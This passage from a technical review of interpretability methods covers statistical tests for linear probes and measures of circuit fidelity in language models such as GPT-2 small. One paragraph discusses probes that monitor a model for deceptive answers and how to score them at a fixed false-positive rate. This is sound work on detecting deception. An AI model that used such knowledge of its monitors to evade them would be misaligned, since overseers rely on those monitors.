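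*Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches by simulation and found that location tests had more power than accuracy tests. The team drew 40 examples with 23 measurements each, added Gaussian noise, and shifted every measurement in one class by 0, 0.25 or 0.5. The location tests were T² and several variants that simplify S for small samples. The accuracy tests used linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and linear support vector machines, scored either by four-fold cross-validation or on the training data. The team computed each p-value from 300 label shuffles and repeated the simulation 1,000 times to measure how often each test rejected at the 0.05 level. No test exceeded that rate of false positives, and the difference in power was clearest at a shift of 0.25.

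Accuracy did worse than location tests partly because it is coarse. Many shuffles tie with the observed score, and ties count against the probe. Breaking ties at random helped only a little, and a smoother accuracy averaged over bootstrap resamples still fell short of the location tests. Another reason is that cross-validation trains each classifier on only part of the data. The comparison somewhat favoured location tests, because they are designed to detect a shift in means. Their advantage shrank when the noise had heavy tails, and disappeared when the classes differed along directions in which the data vary little. In that case, tests without regularisation did best, whether they used means or accuracy.

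The difference was large in real data too. Rosenblatt and colleagues analysed brain scans of about 200 people who each heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. A location test found 1,232 regions that responded differently to the two kinds of sound. An accuracy test found 441, including 399 that the location test also found. Nobody knows the true number of such regions, but both tests used the same shuffles and the same error control.

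A theoretical analysis is kinder to accuracy. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, considered two Gaussian classes with the same known covariance, where the number of dimensions d grows along with the number of examples. The classifier is LDA, which they train on half the data and test on the other half. When the signal is weak, the best possible test has a power of about

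Φ(nΨ²/√(8d) − z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n is the number of examples per class, Ψ² is the squared distance between the true means, scaled as in T², and z is 1.64 for a test at the 0.05 level. The power of the accuracy test depends on n, d and Ψ in the same way, so its rate is optimal. Only a constant factor is worse.

*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021), the published version of that work, puts the accuracy test's relative efficiency at 1/√π, or about 0.564, for classes of equal size. It also extends the result to some classifiers that don't need a known covariance. At that efficiency, the accuracy test needs about 1.8 times as many examples as the best test for the same power. (The 2017 simulation paper gives a factor of 6.3, derived from the 2016 draft.) If the formula above gives the best test a power of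 80%, the accuracy test has only about 40% on the same data. The theory and the simulations are compatible, since a constant factor matters little with abundant data but a great deal with 40 examples.

The loss is harmless for many probes. A part-of-speech probe may have tens of thousands of test words, enough to make even a trivial advantage significant. The loss could matter in a study like Jalal-Kamali's, which had 100 prompts, although neither analysis fits that case well. Each prompt had 8,192 activations, compared with 23 measurements in the simulations, so S has no inverse and only a regularised location test would work. Kim and colleagues suggest a tailored statistic when data are scarce and the researcher can specify the expected difference. They suggest classifier accuracy when the difference is hard to specify and the data are plentiful or highly structured.

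A location test also shows less than accuracy does. The average activations for two kinds of text nearly always differ somewhat, and a significant difference doesn't show how well a probe could classify a new example. Even a classifier's result can be statistically significant when its predictions are poor. Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López (2017), in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, ran 2,331 classification experiments. In 182 of them, the permutation test gave p ≤ 0.045 although the F-score, which combines the share of positives found with the share of positive calls that are right, was below 0.5. Rosenblatt and colleagues accept that a location test can't replace accuracy when the claim is that a particular predictor can extract the information, as in a brain–computer interface. Most claims about probes are of this kind. It makes sense to use a location test first to check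 for any difference at a layer, and then a predictive score to describe what a probe can do with it.

### Unequal classes and thresholds

Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, so it suits the claim that a probe recognises every class and not only the common one. With two classes, its expected value under shuffled labels is 0.5 however unequal the class sizes are, which makes results from different datasets easier to compare. However, it is noisy when one class has few examples. If there are only ten positive examples, getting one more of them right raises the score by five percentage points. Like accuracy, it also depends on the decision threshold.

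AUROC compares the probe's score on every positive example with its score on every negative one, so it needs no threshold. It suits the claim that the probe's score tends to be higher when the property is present. Probes A and B have the same accuracy, but A's AUROC is 0.96 and B's is 0.80, because A's mistakes are closer to the middle of its scale. AUROC is also less coarse than accuracy, since 50 positives and 50 negatives give 2,500 comparisons instead of 100 right-or-wrong answers. It equals the Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard measure of whether one group ranks above another, divided by the number of comparisons.

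Kim and colleagues describe a 2004 proposal by Jerome Friedman to train a classifier on all the data, score the same data with it, and apply a rank test such as Mann–Whitney to the scores. This would fail for a typical linear probe with thousands of inputs and few examples. Such a probe can rank its training examples perfectly under any labels, so the AUROC, which is the Mann–Whitney statistic rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would be 1 for both the real labels and every shuffle. On held-out examples, probes trained on shuffled labels have an AUROC of about 0.5. Under cross-validation, computing AUROC separately for each held-out part is safer, because probes trained on different data may produce scores on different scales.

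AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. If the claim is that a probe could monitor a model for deception, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is more relevant. This is the share of deceptive answers the probe catches when the threshold is set to flag, for example, 1% of honest ones. Suppose one probe scores half the deceptive answers above every honest answer and can't distinguish the other half from honest ones. Its AUROC is 0.75, and at a 1% false-positive rate it catches about half of the deceptive answers. A probe whose scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width can also have an AUROC of 0.75, but it would catch only 8.5% at the same false-positive rate.

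An uninformative probe has a recall of about 1% at a 1% false positive rate, so even a small recall can be well above the null. However, measuring recall at this rate requires many negative examples. With only 100 honest answers as negatives, the one or two highest-scoring answers determine the threshold, and a slightly different sample could change the recall a lot. Researchers should set the threshold on separate data and reset it for every null probe.

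### Numerical properties

R² suits claims about quantities, such as the latitude of a city. A probe trained on shuffled latitudes usually scores below 0 on held-out cities, because it has fitted noise and so predicts worse than the mean. With many inputs and little regularisation, it can score far below 0. A probe can therefore beat the shuffled probes without beating the mean, so a researcher should check both.

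R² depends on how varied the examples are. If a probe predicts cities' latitudes with a root-mean-square error of 5 degrees, and the latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, R² is 1 − 25/625, or 0.96. The same error within a single country, where the standard deviation might be 5 degrees, gives an R² of 0. A probe could get a fairly high worldwide R² by recognising roughly which region a name comes from, without locating cities within that region. Reporting the error in degrees or kilometres, and R² within regions, would show this.

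### Log loss

Log loss suits the claim that activations reduce uncertainty about a label. As a test statistic it is negated so that higher means better. In theory it should also lose less power than accuracy. The likelihood ratio for an example is how much more probable the example is under one class than under the other. In *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019) point out that this ratio equals the odds from the true class probabilities times a known constant. Their test uses a classifier's estimated probabilities to approximate the likelihood ratio test, so with enough data it shouldn't lose information as an accuracy test does. Log loss uses the same probabilities and should have much the same advantage if the probe estimates them well.

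That condition often fails when there are few examples. A single answer that gives the true label a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the total log loss, as much as 87 of probe A's correct answers. Training on shuffled labels makes this worse. A null probe that has fitted noise may give its predicted label a probability of 0.9 and be right half the time, for a log loss of 1.20. Giving each of two labels a probability of 0.5, without using the activations, yields 0.69. A probe with a log loss of 0.9 would therefore beat the null probe but do worse than this baseline. Researchers can reduce the problem by penalising large weights or recalibrating the probabilities on separate data, as long as they do the same for each null probe.

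### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data or numbers of parameters. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that reflects these differences. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels predictable, a probe lets her send a shorter message. But Bob doesn't have her trained probe, so the message length must also account for it.

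The online code does this without sending the probe's weights. Alice divides the data into S blocks and sends the labels of the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

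L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of examples in the first block, pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i, and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. Every term in the sum is a log loss in bits on examples the probe has not yet seen. A probe that learns quickly starts saving bits early, so L is short.

Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech control task, in which each word gets a fixed random tag. On ELMo's word embeddings, their probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which wrongly suggests that the embeddings encode the random tags better. The online code needed 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight and description length in none. Description length was also more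 stable across random seeds. Accuracy put ELMo's first layer above its second with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and below it with another (97.38% against 97.48%), while the gap between the two layers' code lengths stayed large.

A second method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and prunes neurons that add more bits than they save. On the embeddings, it kept 33 and 49 neurons in the probe's later layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. The two codes agreed on nearly all comparisons.

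Description length is less decisive when the comparison is with a randomised network. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them. For part of speech, the online code took 462 kilobits with the embeddings, 294 with a random layer and 192 with the trained first layer. They conclude that a random network gains less than half as much from context as a trained one. This is true of the compression ratio, which rises from 24.5 with the embeddings to 38.5 with the random layer and 58.8 with the trained one. But the random layer saves 168 kilobits and the trained layer 270, so by that measure the random layer gains 62% as much. The share is similar for accuracy, at 68%. In one case, coreference at ELMo's second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network. They report only one randomised version of ELMo, so there is no null distribution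 from which to calculate a p-value.

Description length therefore suits claims about how easily a probe can learn a property from the activations. With shuffled labels there is nothing to learn, so the code should be about as long as it would be without activations, or longer if the probes are overconfident. Voita and Titov's schedule for the online code needs ten probes but takes less computation than that suggests, because most of them train on tiny subsets and the ten training sets together are about the size of the full dataset. The result depends on how the researcher orders and divides the examples, so the order and division must stay the same for every null. With only 100 examples, the early blocks would contain too little data to be useful.

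### Information beyond a baseline

Comparing probe accuracy on a layer with probe accuracy on the word embeddings can hide what the layer adds. For example, a layer might encode part of speech only for words used in an unusual way, such as "run" as a noun. Most words have their usual part of speech, so a probe on that layer would be less accurate than one on the embeddings, and the layer would seem to contain less information about grammar.

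Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe both. If B is the baseline, here the embeddings, and φ is the layer's activations, their statistic is

Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where the brackets mean joining two vectors end to end, 0 is a vector of zeros, and Perf is a probe's performance on held-out data. The layer only gets credit for what it adds to B. If Perf is the negative log loss in bits, the difference estimates conditional usable information: how far the layer lowers the best log loss that this type of probe could reach with B alone.

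For part of speech in ELMo, subtracting the embeddings' score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The information lost in the second layer was mostly already in the embeddings, and the layer kept nearly all of what context had added. Hewitt and colleagues found the same pattern for part of speech in RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, but conditioning made no difference to the trends for named entities or sentiment. For sentiment in ELMo's first layer, the conditional score was 0.17 bits and the simple difference was 0.18. With unlimited data, the conditional score could not be the lower of the two, because a probe can always ignore the embeddings. Estimation error may therefore be about as large as some of the differences between layers.

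The statistic suits the claim that a layer adds usable information to the baseline. It would have helped in the place-name experiment of Méloux and colleagues, where R² from the embeddings fell as they passed through random layers. A layer that adds nothing should score 0, or slightly less because the extra inputs let the probe fit noise. A suitable null keeps each word with its label and shuffles the layer's activations among occurrences of the same word. Shuffling the labels would be wrong because it would also break their relation to the embeddings. Even a random layer can add something by mixing in neighbouring words, so a claim about training still needs a comparison with randomised networks. The extra computation is modest, since the statistic takes two probes instead of one, with twice as many inputs.

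### Single answers and complete pairs

Sometimes the best statistic is specific to the claim. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) tested whether a language model's activations show how evidence bears on a particular causal question. Suppose two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before one group started a new programme. This supports comparing their later sixth-grade results, but it is the wrong evidence for comparing their ninth-grade results. Kong and Li wrote 49 pairs of prompts, with the same evidence but different questions within each pair. In one prompt, the evidence favours or challenges the assumption in question, and in the other, the correct label is "wrong target".

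One study trained linear probes on 144 separate prompts and scored them by balanced accuracy over the three labels and by the number of pairs in which the probe labeled both prompts correctly. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.659 and got 21 pairs right. When the model saw only the evidence, balanced accuracy was still 0.498, but the probe got no pairs right, because the two prompts in a pair were then identical and it couldn't give them different labels.

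Balanced accuracy is a poor fit for this claim. A probe that only detected whether the evidence sounded favourable or unfavourable could label every "favours" and "challenges" prompt correctly and every "wrong target" prompt incorrectly. It would have a balanced accuracy of 0.667, slightly higher than the actual probe's 0.659, but no complete pairs.

Kong and Li ran a separate permutation test for each statistic. They reassigned the labels of the training prompts 1,000 times, each time retraining the probe and testing it on the unchanged pairs. For the main tests, they fixed the regularisation strength in advance. In a variant that left out each type of causal problem in turn during training, they chose the strength by cross-validation and repeated that choice in every permutation. This variant had a balanced accuracy of 0.666 and 20 complete pairs. The way the strength is chosen can affect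 the result. For another model, Qwen3-8B, choosing it on the training prompts instead of fixing it raised the number of complete pairs from 21 to 29.

All the tests gave p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 permutations, but they support different conclusions. A probe that detects only the tone of the evidence could produce the result for balanced accuracy, but not the result for pairs, which requires the probe to change its answer when only the question changes.

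## How is the behavioural fidelity of a circuit measured?

Researchers measure a circuit's behavioural fidelity by ablating the rest of the network and comparing the output with the full model's. The best-known test case is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary" rather than "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The circuit finds the names and outputs the one that appears only once. Its S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's name, and its name-mover heads promote the right one.

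GPT-2 small's accuracy was 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) and 92% on the prompts that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) wrote for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. A circuit that explains the model should therefore reproduce some of its mistakes too.

### Running a circuit on its own

The measurement has four steps.

1. Choose a task and a set of prompts with known right and wrong answers. Some kinds of ablation also need a changed version of each prompt, such as the same sentence with a third name in place of the second "John".
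2. Choose replacement values for everything outside the circuit. These can be zeros, averages, or the activations that the network produces on the changed prompt.
3. Run the network on the original prompt, and substitute the replacement value wherever a signal passes along a connection outside the circuit. The circuit's own components compute as usual from whatever they receive.
4. Compare the output with the full network's output on the same prompt, and average over prompts.

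Zero ablation is the simplest option, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later layers may rely on a component whose output is large and nearly constant on all text, so setting that output to zero can disrupt the network even if the component has nothing to do with names. Mean ablation keeps the constant part by using the component's average activation over a set of prompts, although no real prompt may produce that average. Resampling uses activations the network really produces on the changed prompt, but they may fit badly with the other activations on the original prompt. A fourth option is to add random noise to the word embeddings and use the resulting activations.

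Mean ablation and resampling remove only what varies between prompts. In both versions of the store sentence, for example, the next word should be a name, so components outside the circuit can still supply that information. The choice of changed prompt therefore determines what the circuit has to do. If the changed prompt has three new names, the circuit must both carry the names "Mary" and "John" and work out which one appears twice. If the changed prompt keeps both names and makes Mary the giver, components outside the circuit can still carry the names. The circuit then only has to work out which one appears twice, so it could pass this test and fail the first.

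### Comparing the outputs

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The usual measure for the indirect-object task is the logit difference:

d = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

A difference of 3.0 makes "Mary" e³, or about 20, times as probable as "John". Researchers can compare the circuit with the full network by a ratio or by an absolute difference:

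logit difference recovered = d_circuit / d_full

absolute difference = |d_circuit − d_full|

Others use the probability difference, P("Mary") − P("John"). All of these measures compare only the two names. Suppose the full network gives logits of 15, 12 and 10 to "Mary", "John" and "the", and the circuit gives 5, 2 and 10. The logit difference is 3 in both cases, but the circuit's top answer is "the".

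KL divergence catches this because it compares the whole output distributions:

KL = Σ P_full(w) ln(P_full(w) / P_circuit(w)),

where the sum runs over all tokens w. It is 0 if the distributions are identical. In the example, counting only those three tokens, it is 4.9, which is very high. KL also needs no list of right answers, so researchers can use it for almost any task.

Task accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer. Like a probe's accuracy, it doesn't measure how confident the answers are. A circuit can also score higher by behaving differently from the full network. If the network gets 80% of prompts right and the circuit gets 100%, they disagree on 20% of prompts. Measuring how often the circuit gives the same answer as the network, including when the network is wrong, avoids this problem.

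Causal scrubbing, a 2022 method for testing hypotheses about a network's computation, swaps activations between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Its usual score is based on L, the log loss of the network's next-token predictions:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_full).

Here, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_random is the full network's loss after shuffling the right answers among the prompts. With L_full = 0.5, L_scrubbed = 1.3 and L_random = 4.5, the score is 3.2/4.0, or 0.8. A confident network does very badly on shuffled answers, so L_random is higher than the loss from a cautious guess that ignores the input. If that guess had a loss of 2.5, it would score 0.5, so a circuit with the same score would do no better than ignoring the input.

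### Normalised fidelity

A raw logit difference is hard to interpret unless we know what the network would output with nothing left of the circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore use

f = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty),

where each term is the average logit difference and "empty" means that everything is ablated. Suppose the full network scores 3.0, the empty circuit 0.2 and the circuit 2.6. Then f = 2.4/2.8, or 0.86. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than ablating everything, and 1 means that its average logit difference equals the full network's.

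Leaving out the empty circuit would give 2.6/3.0, or 0.87, which is almost the same because the empty circuit's score of 0.2 is close to zero. With resampling, that score can be far from zero, because the empty circuit's output is the network's output on the changed prompt. If that prompt makes Mary the giver, the network favours "John", and the empty score might be −3.0. A circuit that still scored 2.6 would have a fidelity of 5.6/6.0, or 0.93.

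Scores can also fall below 0. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 that were found automatically and kept 5% of the edges (connections between components). A circuit found on prompts whose first sentence names the giver first scored 0.12 on prompts of that kind, and one found on prompts whose first sentence names the recipient first scored −0.12 on its own kind. A circuit for prompts with three people scored −0.85, which is much worse than ablating everything.

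### Averaging over prompts

Researchers can average the logit differences first and then divide, or calculate f for each prompt and average the results. The two orders can give very different answers. Take two prompts with empty scores of 0:

| | Full network | Circuit | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | |

The ratio of the means is 2/2.25, or 0.89. The mean of the ratios is (0.75 + 2)/2, or 1.38. The circuit falls slightly short of the network under the first calculation and overshoots it by more than a third under the second.

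The mean of ratios depends heavily on prompts where the full network has almost no preference, because their denominators are close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) examined such cases in a task where the model chooses between singular and plural verbs. On one prompt, the distance between f and 1 was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 for a larger circuit. Extreme distances mostly occurred on prompts where the full network's own effect was small, and the gap between circuit and network before dividing also tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extreme scores come from the division and not from bad circuits.

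The ratio of means is more stable because it weights each prompt by the size of the network's effect. It suits a claim about the network's average behaviour, but it gives little weight to prompt 2, where the circuit doubled the effect. The average absolute difference, here 0.75 logits, counts both prompts without division. Wu and colleagues note that earlier studies have defined fidelity over a set of prompts in different ways, so any figure should be reported with its formula.

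### Scores above 1 and errors that cancel

A circuit's score, f, is above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Suppose the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0.2, some components add 4.0 and others subtract 1.2, giving 3.0 for the full network. (Real effects don't usually add up so neatly.) A circuit with only the helpful components has a logit difference of 4.2, so f = 4.0/2.8, or 1.43. This circuit does the task better than the full network, which makes it a less accurate description of the network. For a claim about how the network behaves, the test statistic should therefore be something like −|1 − f|, which is highest when f = 1.

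Even f = 1 doesn't guarantee a match, because errors on different prompts can cancel. If the full network scores 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 7 and −1, both averages are 3. With an empty score of 0, f is 1, although the circuit puts "John" first on the second prompt. The average absolute difference is 4, which shows the mismatch. Errors can't cancel this way in KL either, because it can't be negative on any prompt.

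### KL when the output is nearly certain

KL has a different weakness in that it barely responds to a large change in logits when the network and the circuit are both almost certain of the same answer, because the probabilities hardly change. If "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers, and the logit difference in favour of "Mary" is 10 in the network and 7 in the circuit, both give "Mary" a probability above 99.9%, and KL is about 0.0007. The same drop of 3, from 2 to −1, gives a KL of about 0.83, over a thousand times as much. KL can therefore make a circuit look excellent on easy prompts even when the circuit has lost a good part of the mechanism.

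KL has no upper limit. It is infinite if the circuit gives a token a probability of exactly zero and the full network doesn't. In theory, a language model never gives a token zero probability, but computers round very small numbers down to zero. Wu and colleagues had this problem with Pythia-160M and reported logit and probability differences instead. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) used KL in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* to study whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer, and found that it behaved erratically when the answer was nearly certain.

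### Sensitivity to the ablation

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that fidelity depends strongly on details of the ablation that seem unimportant. They identified six choices:

- the size of the units, such as attention heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- the replacement value
- which token positions to ablate
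- whether to remove information from a run on the original prompt or restore it in a run on the changed one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

One paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices throughout. It then varied the ablation for existing circuits, including the one for identifying indirect objects, and the scores often changed significantly. The paper's explanation is that each ablation gives the circuit a somewhat different task. Comparing a fidelity of 0.9 in one paper with 0.8 in another is therefore risky.

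Ablating a component, such as a head, replaces its output for every later component, whereas ablating one of its connections replaces that output for only one later component. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating components, so Miller and colleagues began by testing the connections directly.

Ignoring this difference can greatly inflate a score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits for copying repeated sequences in five Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections the discovery method had selected, raised the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, but it tested a much larger circuit. In one synthetic network from *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keeping every outgoing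 connection expanded a circuit from 30 connections to 587.

### Overlap with a known circuit

A circuit can contain most of the components of one that researchers worked out by hand and still have low fidelity, so checking this overlap can't replace ablation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov showed this in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). They applied edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge, and looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made indirect-object circuit. Its fidelity was 0%. The equivalent circuit for completing a range of years, such as "from 1732 to 17", had a fidelity of 51%.

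Overlap is a poor substitute for fidelity because it counts every component equally. Information passes through a circuit in stages, so one missing component can block all of it, even if 90% of the components are there. A circuit can also have the right components but the wrong connections between them.

### Fidelity at many circuit sizes

Automated methods usually give each edge an importance score and keep the edges above some threshold. Lowering the threshold gives a larger circuit, and a circuit that contains the whole network has a fidelity of exactly 1. Comparing methods at one size could favour whichever happens to do well there, so Mueller and colleagues plot f against the proportion of edges kept, k, and use two areas:

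CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1, and C_k is the circuit that the method finds at size k. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and join the points with straight lines. For circuits made of whole components or single neurons, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) counts a component as all its outgoing edges and a neuron as a proportional share of them.

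Mueller and colleagues introduced two measures because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. CPR rewards finding the parts of the network that improve its performance on the task. CMD rewards matching the network's behaviour, including behaviour that makes its performance worse. The two can disagree when a circuit overshoots. Here is an example with only three sizes:

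| | f at k = 0 | f at k = 0.5 | f at k = 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Method A scores better on CPR because its circuit leaves out components that push the output away from the right answer. Method B's circuit behaves more like the full network, so it scores better on CMD.

CMD doesn't always reward a method for finding these opposing components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method that correctly ranks them as important will include them early, which lowers f and raises CMD. In the earlier example, helpful components added 4.0 and opposing ones subtracted 1.2, so a small circuit with half of the helpful effect and no opposing components has an f of 0.71. Adding all the opposing components lowers f to 0.29, further from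 1, although the circuit now includes more of what matters to the network's output. The objection is sound for small circuits, but in larger ones, where most of the helpful components are already present, leaving out the opposing ones makes f overshoot 1, which CMD penalises.

The measures can also agree. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which an entry that combined several discovery methods had the best overall scores on both. Some researchers report only one of the two. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD when comparing attribution methods on Llama 3.1.

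Both areas give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges get half the weight, and those with less than 10% get a tenth. A claim that a task depends on a small part of the network therefore also needs a fidelity measurement at that size.

### When a score ranks the worse circuit higher

Researchers also use fidelity to choose between circuits of the same size. Geng and colleagues measured how often this leads to the wrong choice. They used 14 tasks with existing reference circuits. Four, including the one for indirect objects, came from published analyses of language models, and ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small networks built around known circuits. For each task, they created up to 180 variants by swapping some of the reference circuit's parts for others. They scored every circuit by KL (negated, so higher is better), logit difference and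 probability difference, under each of three types of ablation.

To decide which of two circuits was better, Geng and colleagues counted how often each gave the same answer as the full network on 100 new prompts, using resampling. (For the task with years, they counted valid answers instead.) A score misranks a pair if it is higher for the circuit that does worse on this test. The reference circuit is usually the better of the two, but it doesn't have to be. For pairs of one reference circuit and one altered circuit, the misranking rates over all 14 tasks were:

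| Score | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3.4% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Logit difference | 6.0% | 7.1% | 17.3% |
| Probability difference | 6.5% | 4.4% | 25.6% |

Zero ablation was clearly the least reliable, but no score was consistently the best. On the indirect-object task, the logit difference misranked 142 of 180 pairs under zero ablation, while KL divergence misranked 7. Under mean ablation, the logit difference misranked 9 and KL divergence misranked 61.

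Some features of the study make these figures weaker evidence. The test that decides which circuit is better uses resampling, so it favours scores that also use resampling. Geng and colleagues also used raw logit and probability differences without comparing them with the full network's. A circuit whose difference is larger than the full network's therefore scores better than one that matches it, which may explain some of the errors.

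Many of the misrankings under resampling are also too small to matter. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of altered circuits on the four tasks with published circuits, the median gap among pairs that KL misranked was 1 percentage point, and only 12% of the gaps were 5 points or more. A 1-point gap could easily be chance, since a single answer on the indirect-object task accounts for a third of a point. The misrankings under zero ablation are much more serious, with a median gap of 14 points and 65% of gaps at least 5 points.

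Misranking was more common among circuits that automated methods had found. On the same four tasks, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits from the same method:

| Score | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Logit difference | 16.4% | 27.0% | 38.2% |
| Probability difference | 17.6% | 30.4% | 39.9% |

Circuits from the same method are often similar in quality, which makes them harder to rank. Misranked pairs differed by an average of 1 to 2 points under resampling and 4 to 6 under zero ablation. Some automated circuits also did better than the published ones. The published circuit for completing Python documentation matched its network's answer on only 34% of test prompts, and three of the four discovery methods beat that on average.

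Geng and colleagues think ablation causes some of these errors by changing the inputs that the circuit's components receive. A circuit can then score well because it still works with the replacement values, even if it reproduces the network's answers less well. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that KL had misranked on two separate sets of prompts, and restored some of the full network's activations outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking on both sets.

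The search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and some put back 80% of the eligible groups of connections, which leaves little of the original ablation. The stronger evidence comes from the 60 pairs where restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. In a typical case, this meant restoring the connections into a single component.

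## What should a circuit's fidelity be compared with?

A fidelity score is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, give the indirect-object circuit as an example. Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 0.2 for it, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the full network. Whether 0.2 is good depends on how circuits that weren't chosen for the task would score. Shi and colleagues therefore compared published circuits with random ones from the same network, and designed three stricter tests.

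They tested six circuits. Four came from earlier research on trained networks:

- the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small
- the greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes a range of years
- the docstring circuit, in a four-layer transformer, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function
- the induction circuit, in a two-layer transformer, which continues a repeated sequence, such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley"

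The other two belong to networks built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. One reverses a sequence, and the other calculates the proportion of tokens that are "x".

### Random circuits from the same network

Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by combining random paths from the network's input to its output until the circuit had at least a chosen number of edges. For each size, they built 100 random circuits and counted how many were less faithful than the published one. They measured faithfulness by the squared difference between the circuit's task score and the full network's, averaged over prompts.

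The null hypothesis is that the published circuit beats at most 90% of random circuits. If it beats exactly 90%, the number of wins in 100 comparisons follows a binomial distribution, so

p = P(X ≥ number of wins), where X ~ Binomial(100, 0.9).

Suppose a circuit is compared with 100 random circuits, and the null hypothesis is that it beats at most 90% of all such circuits. A binomial test gives p = 0.058 for 95 wins and p = 0.024 for 96, so the circuit needs at least 96 wins to pass at the 0.05 level. The usual p-value formula has the same cut-off here, because four losses give 5/101. That formula tests whether the circuit could itself be a random draw, whereas the binomial test treats the circuit as fixed and supports a claim about its percentile. The researcher can make this claim more demanding by raising the 90% threshold. A circuit that wins all 100 comparisons would still pass at 97%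 (p = 0.048), but not at 98% (p = 0.13).

Shi and colleagues call this the sufficiency test. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed it even when the random circuits had 90% of the network's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits that had 30% of the edges.

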